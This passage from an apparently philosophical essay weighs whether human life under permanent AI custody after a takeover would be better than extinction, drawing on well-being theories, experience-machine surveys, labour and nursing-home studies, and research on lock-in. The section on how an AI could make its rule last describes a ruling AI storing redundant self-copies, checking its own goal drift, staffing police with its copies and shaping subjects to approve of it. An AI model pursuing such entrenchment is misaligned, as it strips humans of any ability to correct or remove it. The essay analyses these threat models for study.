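of the value of a free life. If w is 60 and f is 40, to take invented numbers, custody loses 40%. It loses 100% only if w is zero. To equate custody with death, someone needs a further premise, and three are possible.

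Few people could accept the implications of the first view, that nothing else in life is worth having without freedom. If this were true of everyone subject to a master, friendships and children would have added nothing to the lives of enslaved people. The same would apply to everyone whose boss could fire them at will. Krook (2025) comes close to this view in *When Autonomy Breaks*. He imagines a well-meaning AI that places the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone judged unable to make their own. Krook argues that people who handed over their choices in this way would lose any coherent meaning in their lives.

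A second possible premise is that domination is an evil in its own right, which lowers the value of a life by some amount d. A life in custody is then worth w − d, which is below zero if d is greater than w. This premise is coherent, but it needs an argument that d is so large, and Pettit's theory does not give a value for d. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats non-domination as one good among others, and notes that republicans still have to work out how much it matters relative to the rest. Pettit's reasons for putting it first are largely practical. He argues that a political programme works best if it concentrates on a few core values, and that promoting non-domination brings many other benefits. This gives governments a reason to prioritise freedom, but it does not show that unfree people would be better off dead.

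The third premise is that no amount of other goods can make up for lost freedom. Krook assumes this and defends it with the example of the "happy slave". Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were content, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The example shows that apparent contentment does not justify slavery, but it does not test whether freedom outweighs real happiness, because Krook denies that the slaves were truly happy.

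Even if the third premise is true, it does not settle whether custody is better than death, because dead people are not free either. Pettit holds that someone who lacks the capacity to make a choice is not a candidate for freedom in it. If the aim is for people to enjoy freedom, neither custody nor extinction achieves it, and everything else in life makes custody better. Extinction would be better if the aim were to have as little domination as possible, since nobody would be left to dominate. But that aim is much less plausible, because it would also favour painlessly ending the human race today, given that people already dominate one another.

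People sometimes risk their lives for freedom, which might seem to show that they value it more than life. It shows something weaker. Suppose someone in custody could try to escape, with a probability p of dying and otherwise a free life. On the simple model, the attempt is worthwhile if

(1 − p)(w + f) > w,

which is true whenever p is less than f / (w + f). Someone willing to take a risk of up to 40% therefore thinks that custody loses about 40% of the value of a free life. Only someone who would choose certain death over custody thinks it loses all of it.

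Luck compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome is a hijacking that ends with everyone walking off after a few traumatic days, and the worst is a crash that kills them all, nobody should board. But passengers already in the air should still hope for the hijacking. Custody, unlike the hijacking, is supposed to last, though people living under it could not be certain that it would. If they had a probability r of eventually regaining their freedom, a life in custody would be worth about w + rf on average, while extinction would end any chance of regaining it.

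## Would the survivors' lives be good ones?

The last section's model of life in custody used a single number, w, for everything good in it except freedom, including friendship, pleasure and knowledge. An AI that chose to could make some of these goods more plentiful than ever. Whether the people who received them would live well depends on what makes a life good.

Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for a person in itself, unlike money, which people want only for what it brings. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* both sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter. Desire theorists think a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and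 their lists usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement.

### Scoring the comfortable Earth

According to hedonism, life on the comfortable Earth could be excellent. The AI would have removed disease and poverty, and it could probably treat depression and chronic pain better than any doctor. Powerlessness would make life worse only to the extent that people felt bad about it.

Desire theories give a more mixed result, because the answer depends on exactly what people want. A cancer researcher who wants the disease gone gets her wish when the AI cures it, but if she wants to cure it herself, she never can. On the comfortable Earth, wishes for health, time and company would largely be met. A wish for humans to govern themselves or settle other stars would not, however pleasant life was. Later generations might never form such wishes, and their lives would then count as better on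 these theories than the lives of people who remembered humans being in charge.

On an objective list theory of well-being, lives on the comfortable Earth would score well on pleasure and friendship, and probably on knowledge, since people could learn whatever the AI was willing to teach. They would score lower on achievement, and lower still on self-direction if the list includes it. How good the lives would be overall depends on how much each item counts, and list theorists rarely give weights.

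| Theory | Compared with an ordinary life today | Compared with a human-directed future with the same technology |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Probably much better | About the same |
| Satisfied desires | Better for most people, unless self-rule is what they want most | Worse, depending on how much people want to be in charge |
| Objective goods | More pleasure, health and free time, less achievement and self-direction | Worse on self-direction, and perhaps on achievement |

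None of these theories suggests that life on the comfortable Earth would be worse than being dead. On these theories, it could also pass the earlier test, based on Bostrom's figures and a 3% discount rate, which requires a year in long-lived custody to be worth at least 56% of a year now. A hedonist would expect a year in custody to be worth more than a year now. A list theorist who gave achievement and self-direction half the weight might put it close to 56%.

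The self-governing Earth would do better than the comfortable one on the second and third theories, because people would still write laws and compete in elections. The managed reserve would probably do worse on all three, since the AI would decide where people lived and how many there were.

### The experience machine

Custody scores best under hedonism, so it matters whether hedonism is true. The most famous argument against it comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines. Users would seem to write great poems and to love and be loved, and they would not remember having plugged in. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside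 to help others. If only pleasure mattered, people should plug in for life.

Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave an earlier version of the story to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven found that 71% did in a later test with a shorter text. Many philosophers have taken such answers as decisive, reasoning that people refuse because contact with reality is good for them, apart from how it feels.

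A rival explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are even without a good reason. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this idea by reversing the story. He told students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and asked whether they would leave. About 24 students answered each version.

| What the students learned about their real life | Share who would leave the machine |
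|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| It is nothing like the life they have known | 41% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the result of the reversed case in general, which exaggerates the change from Nozick's version. That figure comes from the prison version, and a person could value reality a great deal and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. In the other three versions, roughly half the students stayed, still far more than the 16% who would have entered the machine in Weijers's test, though the two experiments used different students and wording. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that leaving the machine means losing everyone one knows, so staying may be a reasonable attachment to people and not a bias.

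Weijers tried to make neither option the status quo. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half much more. This time 55% recommended the machine. In a 2019 talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers broke the rise of about 40 percentage points into three steps. He attributed 16 points to removing distracting details from Nozick's story, 12 to having students choose for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. On these figures, status quo bias in the narrow sense explains less than a third of the change.

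Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives were not equally happy, so someone who thought that pleasure and reality both matter, but pleasure more, would send him back to the machine. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they couldn't call the lives equally good, but Rowland had asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A larger problem is that when the lives are equally happy, even a slight suspicion that reality matters is enough to decide between them. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much happiness they would give up for it.

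Status quo bias therefore means the argument against hedonism is not decisive, but it does not show that hedonism is true. It also makes testimony about custody unreliable. People today may recoil from custody partly because it is unfamiliar, and people born into it may defend it partly because it is all they have known.

### Real friends in a managed world

People on the comfortable Earth would have real friends, eat real food and know real facts about their situation, unlike people in an experience machine. In his 2019 talk, Weijers reported that 42% of 140 Americans thought accepting a permanent place in such a machine would be best for themselves. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% accepted. Much of what people valued in reality seems to have been the company of family and friends, which custody need not take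 away.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves their perception of the world intact. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is closer to the comfortable Earth than the machine is, although people who took it could still change their circumstances.

An AI could make the two cases more alike by staging people's successes. It might let a chemist "discover" a compound the AI had known about for years, or arrange for a political campaign to win. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for gain. Most people think his life is worse than the life of a man who has the same feelings and a loving family. On a desire theory or an objective list theory, an honest AI would be a better custodian than a flattering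 one, even if nobody could tell them apart.

### Comfort without work

No experiment has put contented people under a ruler they cannot remove, but several studies cover parts of the situation. The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on a textile mill until it closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in 1931 and 1932, using family records, diaries, interviews and observation.

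The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. The researchers watched people walk along the main street, and about two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with a tenth of the women, who still had households to run. Most families seemed resigned, and only a minority still made plans.

The village was desperately poor as well as out of work, so it is a less clear warning about custody than it looks. Families lived on relief payments worth a fraction of their old wages, and many lost even those. There was no comparison village where people had secure incomes but no work. The difference between men and women is the most useful evidence for judging custody. Husbands and wives shared the same poverty, so the difference suggests that having things to do mattered separately from money. Jahoda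 later argued that a job gives people a timetable, regular activity, contact with others, a shared purpose and a place in society. People on the comfortable Earth could get most of these from clubs, schools and festivals, if they took the trouble to run them.

Recent cash-transfer trials have raised people's income without taking their work away. OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income Americans, chosen at random from a group of 3,000, and $50 a month to the rest. The larger payments led people to work one to two hours less a week and spend more time on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but those gains had gone by the second. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, though most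 people contacted in both groups did not reply.

These trials give little support to the idea that unearned money demoralises people, or to the idea that comfort makes them lastingly happier. But recipients knew the money would stop, most of the Americans still had jobs, and nobody lost any power over their own lives, so the trials resemble custody in its comfort and in very little else.

### Health and control

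The Whitehall studies of British civil servants are the usual evidence that powerlessness makes people ill. The first began in 1967 and followed more than 17,500 men. Those in the lowest grade, such as messengers and doorkeepers, died at three times the rate of those in the highest. Smoking, blood pressure and other known risks explained no more than 40% of the differences between grades. The second study recruited 10,308 men and women between 1985 and 1988 and found a similar gradient. One popular explanation is that people lower down have less control over how and when they work.

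Later evidence for that explanation is weak. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, reviewed 26 studies and found that people with little control at work had a 10% higher risk of heart disease. If 100 in every 1,000 people would otherwise develop it, that means ten more cases. People with "job strain", the combination of low control and high demands, had a 14% higher risk. The increase was 18% in studies that asked workers about their own jobs but 6% in studies that estimated strain from a person's occupation, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Bonde and colleagues conclude that nobody has established a causal link and that any true effect is probably small.

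A Danish study of 1.66 million employees shows the difficulty. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* (Rugulies, Framke and colleagues, 2020) found a 10% higher rate of heart disease among people with job strain. But compared with people who never had job strain, the rate was 20% higher both for people whose strain had just begun and for those whose strain had just ended. If strain itself caused heart disease, the end of strain should not be linked to as large an increase as its start. According to Bonde and colleagues, the link with strain at the start of the study also disappeared once the analysis allowed for education.

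Even a solid result would transfer poorly to custody. These studies compare people of different ranks in the same organisation, whereas under custody every human would have the same ruler, and the AI might remove most differences in rank among humans. In Finland, Väänänen and colleagues followed industrial workers for 18 years and found that unpredictable work was linked to heart attacks but a lack of freedom to make decisions was not. A competent AI could make life very predictable. It could also presumably cure heart disease, which would outweigh a 10% increase many times over.

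### The nursing home

A nursing home is a closer model, because residents are safe and fed while other people run their lives. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Langer and Rodin tested whether more control would make residents healthier and happier, using two floors of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices and gave each a plant to look after. On the other, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Within weeks, the first group seemed more alert, more active and happier.

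Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the second. This result made the study famous, but it is the weakest part. An erratum corrected the probability of so large a difference arising by chance from well under 1% to about 8%. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, an article in the care-home trade publication McKnight's, quotes the erratum's advice that "a more cautious interpretation" is necessary. It also reports that James Coyne, a psychologist, called the experiment small and poorly controlled.

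Other features of the design also make the happiness result uncertain. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, lists only 45 people in the happiness data and a non-response rate of 51%. Each treatment was also given to just one floor, so a kinder nurse or a stomach bug on either floor could have produced a difference.

If the effect is real, it is as much an argument for custody as against it. The residents with plants had no more power over the home than before, because the administrator had given them their choices and could have taken them back. An AI could give people similar choices by letting them run their own kitchens, gardens and towns. They would still be dominated, but they might get whatever psychological benefit control brings.

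### When machines do everything better

People on the comfortable Earth would have to find something to do even though a machine could do it better, and so would people in a future that humans directed, if they had superintelligence. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is about that happier case, distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even unpaid effort loses its point. For example, going to the gym makes little sense if a pill gives the same fitness, and reading to a child makes less sense if a robot does it better and the child prefers the robot.

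Bostrom thinks much of what makes life good would remain. People could feel great pleasure, have rich experiences of art and nature, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain on foot, which they couldn't achieve by having a machine carry them up. Other purposes come from ties between people. If a woman wants her brother to speak at her wedding, a machine can't take his place, even if it would give a better speech.

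The philosopher John Danaher reaches a similar view in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks paid work is bad for many people and welcomes its end, but he fears that automation elsewhere will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines solve every scientific and moral problem, humans can only watch. People could merge with technology to keep up, but Danaher prefers that they give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, among which he counts crafts, sports and invented worlds. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

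People disagree about whether games are enough for a good life. Chess players can still enjoy the game and improve for decades even though computers play far better, which supports Danaher's view that games can be enough. But most chess players also have something in their lives that matters outside chess, and nobody has tried living in a society where games are all that matters.

In his essays on "fun theory", Yudkowsky argues that people need real challenges and that a life without difficulty would be a poor utopia. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans live in luxury among vastly superior machines called Minds. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds make all the important decisions and the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. He would prefer powerful AI that is not a person and does not take over that role. The Culture is a fairly good picture of comfortable custody,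 and many readers would love to live there.

Machines might also replace people as company. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, a superintelligence gives every uploaded human a circle of artificial friends designed for them. The friends are conscious and delightful, and nobody needs another human again. The 68% in Weijers's talk suggests how a society might drift towards this. Each person who withdraws into artificial company leaves the others with fewer reasons to stay, so a community could dissolve even though most members would have preferred to keep it.

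### Which losses belong to custody?

Many of these losses would come with any superintelligence. They count against custody when we compare it with the present world, but they largely cancel out when we compare it with a future in which humans have superintelligence and remain in charge.

| Loss | With superintelligence under human direction | What custody adds |
|---|---|---|
| Being needed at work | Mostly lost, unless people reserve some work for humans | People can reserve work only if the AI agrees |
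| Making discoveries first | Mostly lost, unless people choose to hold the AI back | The AI decides what it reveals |
| Depending on other humans | At risk from artificial friends | People can't restrict the AI that provides the friends |
| Deciding what kind of society to have | Kept | Lost, or limited to what the AI allows |

The right-hand column lists less ordinary misery than one might expect. Custody mainly removes people's power to respond to problems. A self-governing society that became bored or lonely could ban artificial companions, leave a branch of mathematics to human beginners or slow the whole process down. People in custody could do this only with permission, although a considerate AI might grant it and might notice the problem sooner than a parliament would.

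Custody also takes away the one job superintelligence would otherwise leave to people: deciding what the future should be like. Machines could advise on this, but the future would reflect people's own choice only if they made it themselves. Bostrom's and Danaher's answers are therefore somewhat less reassuring for custody than for the worlds they had in mind. The size of the difference depends on how many people would take part in such decisions, and most people today spend little time on politics.

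### Contentment the AI has produced

People in custody who say they are happy might be lying or deceiving themselves, as the case of the "happy slave" showed. They might also be sincerely happy because they have lowered their hopes. The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which are wishes that have shrunk to fit what is available. His model was the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen used similar cases to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how deprived people are doing, since someone with very little may learn to be pleased with small mercies.

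A hedonist has to accept the survivors' happiness as real if the feelings are real, whatever caused them. Low expectations can then improve a person's life by making them happier. Desire theorists have more trouble. Parfit imagined someone being offered an addiction to a harmless drug that gives no pleasure, with a free supply for life. The addict would wake every morning with an intense desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. If well-being were just the sum of satisfied desires, the offer would be wonderful, but almost nobody would want it. Parfit suggested counting people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction.

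This answer works as long as people still have preferences that the AI did not give them. If an AI offered today's adults a treatment that would make them stop caring about self-government, they could judge the offer by what they care about now. Those who refused and were treated anyway would have a strong complaint, even if they later no longer wanted to make it.

The altered population is harder to judge, because an AI that can produce a wish can also produce approval of it. These people might learn exactly how the AI had bred or trained them, calmly think it over, and be glad. We can't dismiss their wishes merely because something else shaped them, since evolution and parents shaped everyone's wishes, and nobody thinks a love of music is worthless because it began with a mother's singing. But the AI would choose wishes that made people easy to keep, whether or not those wishes were good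 for anyone. Parents sometimes do this too, but their children meet other adults and can rebel, and the AI might have bred out the ability to do either.

Offering the altered people a chance to leave would not show whether their lives were good. They might refuse because their lives were good, or only because of the attachment to the familiar that kept half of De Brigard's students in the machine. A better test would be what they could still do. People who could learn, argue, love particular individuals and change their minds would have much of what an objective list contains, even if they had no interest in running the world. If the AI had removed those abilities and left only placid enjoyment, a list theorist would say that their lives had become much worse, while a hedonist would see no loss. Someone who is unsure which of them is right should think such a life worse than one on the comfortable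 Earth, but has no reason yet to think it worse than no life at all.

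## What would be lost if human development stopped?

The survivors' lives could be good in every generation without ever getting better. Custody might end four things that people call development: scientific discovery by humans, moral progress, growth in population and wealth, and the growth of individuals beyond present human limits. Some of these would have to end eventually under custody, but others would end only if the AI chose to end them.

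In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant distinguished two senses of disempowerment. Humans might permanently lose access to the stars while their civilisation kept developing in its own direction, or AI systems might intervene and manipulate civilisation until it suited the AIs' tastes. The self-governing Earth fits the first description and the altered population fits the second. The comfortable Earth could fit either, depending on how far the AI's management of the economy and institutions shaped what people wanted. Another participant doubted that the difference would matter much to anyone except world leaders. It might be hard to notice within one lifetime, but over thousands of years it would determine whether people's way of life came from earlier people or from the AI.

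### What custody must end and what it only could

Human science could continue under AI custody. The AI would only need to block research that threatened its control, such as work on rival AI systems, though it could block far more. Even if humans stayed in control, discovery would eventually run out once they reached technological maturity and had nothing major left to invent. If the AI shared mature technology with humans, they would escape permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense, even if no human ever discovered anything again.

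Humans confined to one planet would have a fixed stock of resources. If those resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Population growth could then push people back to bare subsistence unless someone limited births. Energy use gives a rough idea of when growth might end. Humanity uses about a ten-thousandth of the power that reaches Earth as sunlight, so growth of 2% a year would use all of it in about 465 years. People could still get more out of each watt after that, but only up to a limit.

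Human direction would postpone this limit by at most a few thousand years. If power use kept growing at the same 2% a year, humans would need the output of all 4 billion reachable galaxies within about 4,000 years, but no ship could have travelled more than 4,000 light years by then. Custody would still rule out the slower expansion that could continue for billions of years after exponential growth ended.

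The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that the cap a fixed share of matter puts on individual minds would also keep humans below the strongest AI systems. The cap would tighten in the very distant future as the universe ran short of usable resources, but it could still be very high by present standards. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If eight billion people divided Earth's sunlight equally, each would have 25 million watts, enough to run more than a million brains. If there were a thousand times as many people, each would have enough for about 1,250 brains, so population growth would compete with the growth of individuals.

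*Levels of Doom*, another LessWrong essay, gives a reason to object even to such a generous limit. In its good future, humans can become more than human, with "no hard ceiling on relevance". On the comfortable Earth, people might become far wiser than anyone alive today but still have purely ornamental roles. The essay also lists restrictions an AI could impose but would not have to, such as forbidding people to run their minds on faster hardware or leaving them to die of old age.

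People might also want their growth to be their own. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without making their decisions for them. On this view, people could develop freely in an AI-run world, but if the AI rewrote someone's brain, the new brain's decisions would not be that person's. One commenter replied that people might defer to the AI so much that they never learned skills such as controlling their short-term urges. Growth could stop in this way even if the AI forbade nothing.

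Moral progress is harder to classify. People in custody could still change their minds about right and wrong unless the AI prevented it, and on the self-governing Earth they could also change their laws. But they could not make the AI act on what they had learned.

### How an AI could make its rule last

Lasting custody requires lock-in, a point after which some feature of civilisation is very unlikely to change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that an institution could keep its values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper assumes that the institution's AI systems faithfully share its goals, and it does not cover what would be possible after an AI takeover. But a ruling AI could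 use most of the same methods.

The AI would begin by storing complete copies of itself. A stored mind could give its opinion on cases its makers never imagined, whereas later readers of a written constitution fill its gaps in their own way. Copying also protects against damage. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and the AI resets all the copies every year to the majority value. The chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the AI would keep them far apart.

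Perfect storage would not stop a working AI from changing its goals as it learned about the world. To check for drift, it could restart the original version, describe a difficult decision to it, and see whether it agreed. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them argue. If some line of thought kept leading to disagreement, it could avoid the subject, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology to stay in power. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, similarly argues that a world dictatorship could apply a rule against all change more easily than a rule against only the changes that threaten it.

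Human regimes also change because rulers die. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Immortality alone would therefore do little to keep a ruler in power if he could still lose a war or be overthrown in a coup. An AI could avoid coups by staffing its army and police with copies of itself. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this with an uploaded mind.

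The next generation might reject the arrangement, but a ruler able to design its subjects could make them approve of it. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI is more likely to take this form than to terrorise unwilling citizens. A sufficiently powerful AI might not need its subjects' approval. If it did not depend on people for anything, it would have little reason to care what they thought, and it could allow free debate because debate could not threaten it.

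Outsiders remain a danger to a society that stops developing. Japan almost entirely gave up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An AI that ruled the whole planet would face no outsiders, except perhaps aliens, but it would still have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman calculate that it would have the resources to assign an AI guard to every human, though they doubt that it would need to.

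The AI would not need all of these methods at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a regime that is secure for 10 years uses them to become secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. To last indefinitely, the regime must also become less likely to lose power in each successive period. As an invented example, a regime might have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If that chance halves with each new period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. If it stays at 10%, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years.

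A misaligned AI might struggle to give its successors the goals it intends, since its own makers failed at the same task. That failure would not necessarily help the people in its custody. If they were alive only because the AI cared about them slightly, a small change in values from one AI to the next could lead to their deaths.

### If values had stopped changing in 1700

Lock-in is most worrying when the values it preserves contain a serious mistake. In 1700, slavery was lawful throughout Europe's colonies in the Americas. Some people already objected, including Quakers in Pennsylvania who had signed a protest in 1688, but few in power agreed. Britain did not abolish its slave trade until 1807, and Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888.

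Suppose Europe's rulers had owned an AGI in 1700 and told it to enforce their laws forever. When abolitionists challenged slavery in the 1780s, the AI would have restarted its original version, asked whether the law allowed people to own slaves, and been told that it did. The revolt that began in Haiti in 1791 would have failed against an army that never tired or changed sides. Even if most people had come to hate slavery, they would have had no way to end it.

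People today probably have blind spots too. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes how moral concern can widen from the tribe to all humanity, then to animals and perhaps to digital minds. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a scenario in which people fix an AI's goals in 2026 without properly considering whether digital minds can suffer. By 2050 they recognise the omission, but the AI is too entrenched to change. In custody, the problem could be worse because the fixed values might never have been human ones. People on the self-governing Earth could abolish factory farming at home, but if they learned that the AI's workers elsewhere were suffering, they could only ask it to stop.

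Long lives might also slow moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether morality works the same way. If a fixed population of eight billion lived for 1,400 years each, only 5.7 million people could be born each year, down from roughly 130 million today. Long lives could also slow moral progress under human direction, although humans with access to other planets could make room for more young people.

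The 1700 example depends on what the AI preserves. Many slaveholders professed to believe that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. An AI that had preserved this principle and applied it consistently might have freed the slaves long before humans did. This fits how *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress, as getting better at pursuing a fixed moral objective with the same resources. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. This kind of lock-in would protect moral progress only if the ruler cared about the results of human reflection.

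### Values can also get worse

The 1700 example uses a change that almost everyone now welcomes. Values have also changed for the worse, and someone able to make Germany's constitution permanent in 1928 would have had good reason to do so. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless, because fascists might take over later. People also judge past changes by the values those changes produced. A slaveholder from 1700 might have called abolition moral decay, and people today might say the same about the morality of 2300.

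Even a kind AI might make people's values worse. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people can use an AI that stops them from cheating. This makes their promises believable, so people who cooperate only when others do can safely cooperate. But it also gives selfish people a material advantage, and the share of cooperators falls over time until nobody wants the AI. If people can refuse to deal with one another, the AI can sustain cooperation without this effect, although selfishness may still prevail. A ruling AI could keep enforcing good behaviour whether or not people wanted it to, so people might behave well for centuries while caring less and less about one another.

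Human thought might also become narrower without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines a loop in which AI systems learn people's beliefs and then teach those beliefs back to them. In its model, this loop, combined with too much trust in the AI, makes a whole population confident of something false. Real chat records partly supported the hypothesis, since the variety of concepts in them fell around the release of some new models. People in custody who learned nearly everything from one AI would be at greater risk.

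### Could the AI make moral progress itself?

If an AI could reason about ethics better than people, moral progress might continue without them. *Bounded Morality* recommends building AI whose moral reasoning expands with its computing power, because an AI that copied human judgments might also copy human limitations. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), recent chatbots already resolve difficult dilemmas well and seem to have reached the highest stages of moral reasoning in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme.

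But an AI can reason well about dilemmas without caring about the answers. Greater capacity, as *Bounded Morality* defines it, helps an AI pursue whatever moral objective it already has, so an AI with a bad objective would only pursue it more effectively. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also offers the reassurance that people can monitor chatbots and retrain those that make systematic mistakes, but people in AI custody could not do that.

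If moral truths exist and any sufficiently reflective mind would discover and follow them, the AI might eventually reach the same values as humans, or better ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that such convergence is possible but note that an institution could avoid it by refusing to do the philosophy. For someone who expects convergence, an AI's willingness to question its values should therefore matter more than what those values are now.

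### Has humanity ever chosen its future?

Assadi's account of history makes custody look less like a break with the past. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

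Without a takeover, humanity might still get such a future. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds compete so hard that they lose consciousness because it gives them no economic advantage. Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or weapons that favour defence so much that groups can ignore their competitors. If competition is bound to shape the future when all three are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

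P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. With an invented 50% for each, this is 12.5%. Even if an evolutionary future were worthless, that chance would reduce the expected value of avoiding a takeover by only an eighth. Someone who thought all three safeguards unlikely would have to reduce it much more.

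Assadi does not deny that humanity has made some collective choices. States agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and some constitutions have shaped politics for centuries. He also thinks AGI might let humanity choose its long-term future for the first time, by preserving the values people give it and ending the pressure to compete. Custody would end that pressure too, but the AI would choose the future. On his account, people would lose an opportunity that no earlier generation had, which may be a greater loss than losing the limited control they have today.

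### Is stability a tragedy?

Near-stagnation was normal for most of human history. Assadi notes that sustained economic growth is only a few centuries old, and that some Andaman Islanders still live much as people did in the Stone Age. Few people would call such lives worthless just because the islanders' grandchildren will probably live the same way. A society can keep the same kinds of tools for thousands of years while its songs, stories and friendships keep changing.

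*Complex Novelty* quotes a less comforting example of contentment from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software gives him a new passion at random intervals. His previous passion was mathematics, and he proved important results without caring that no other mathematician would ever see them. He is happy and even makes discoveries, but they do not lead to anything. Many readers will find his life sad, though it is hard to tell whether they object to the repetition or to the software that determines what he wants.

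On two imaginary planets, people are equally happy, healthy and wise in every century. Each generation on one planet creates new art and institutions, while each generation on the other repeats what the last one did. Someone who prefers the changing planet values development for its own sake. They should strongly prefer the self-governing Earth to a reserve where nothing changes, even if people in both are equally content.

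Someone who sees no difference between the planets values development only for its results. They hardly care who discovers a cure as long as patients get it, so an AI that shared its knowledge could make up for most of the loss of human science. It could not make up for lost moral progress so easily, because people would have to trust it to correct mistakes that it might not regard as mistakes.

Valuing technical progress for its own sake also has an awkward consequence. A human-directed civilisation that reached technological maturity after 10,000 years and lasted a billion years would have nothing left to invent for 99.999% of its history. Anyone who thinks a civilisation is worthless once invention stops would have to call nearly all of that history worthless, even though humans were in charge throughout.

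## What do dependent and conquered peoples show?

Whole peoples have lived for generations under a power they could neither defeat nor vote out, and many of them still exist. Their histories are the nearest thing to evidence about long custody. The comparison with AI covers only power, because the conquerors had better weapons or larger numbers but, though they often claimed to be wiser than the people they ruled, they were not.

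### Wards of the United States

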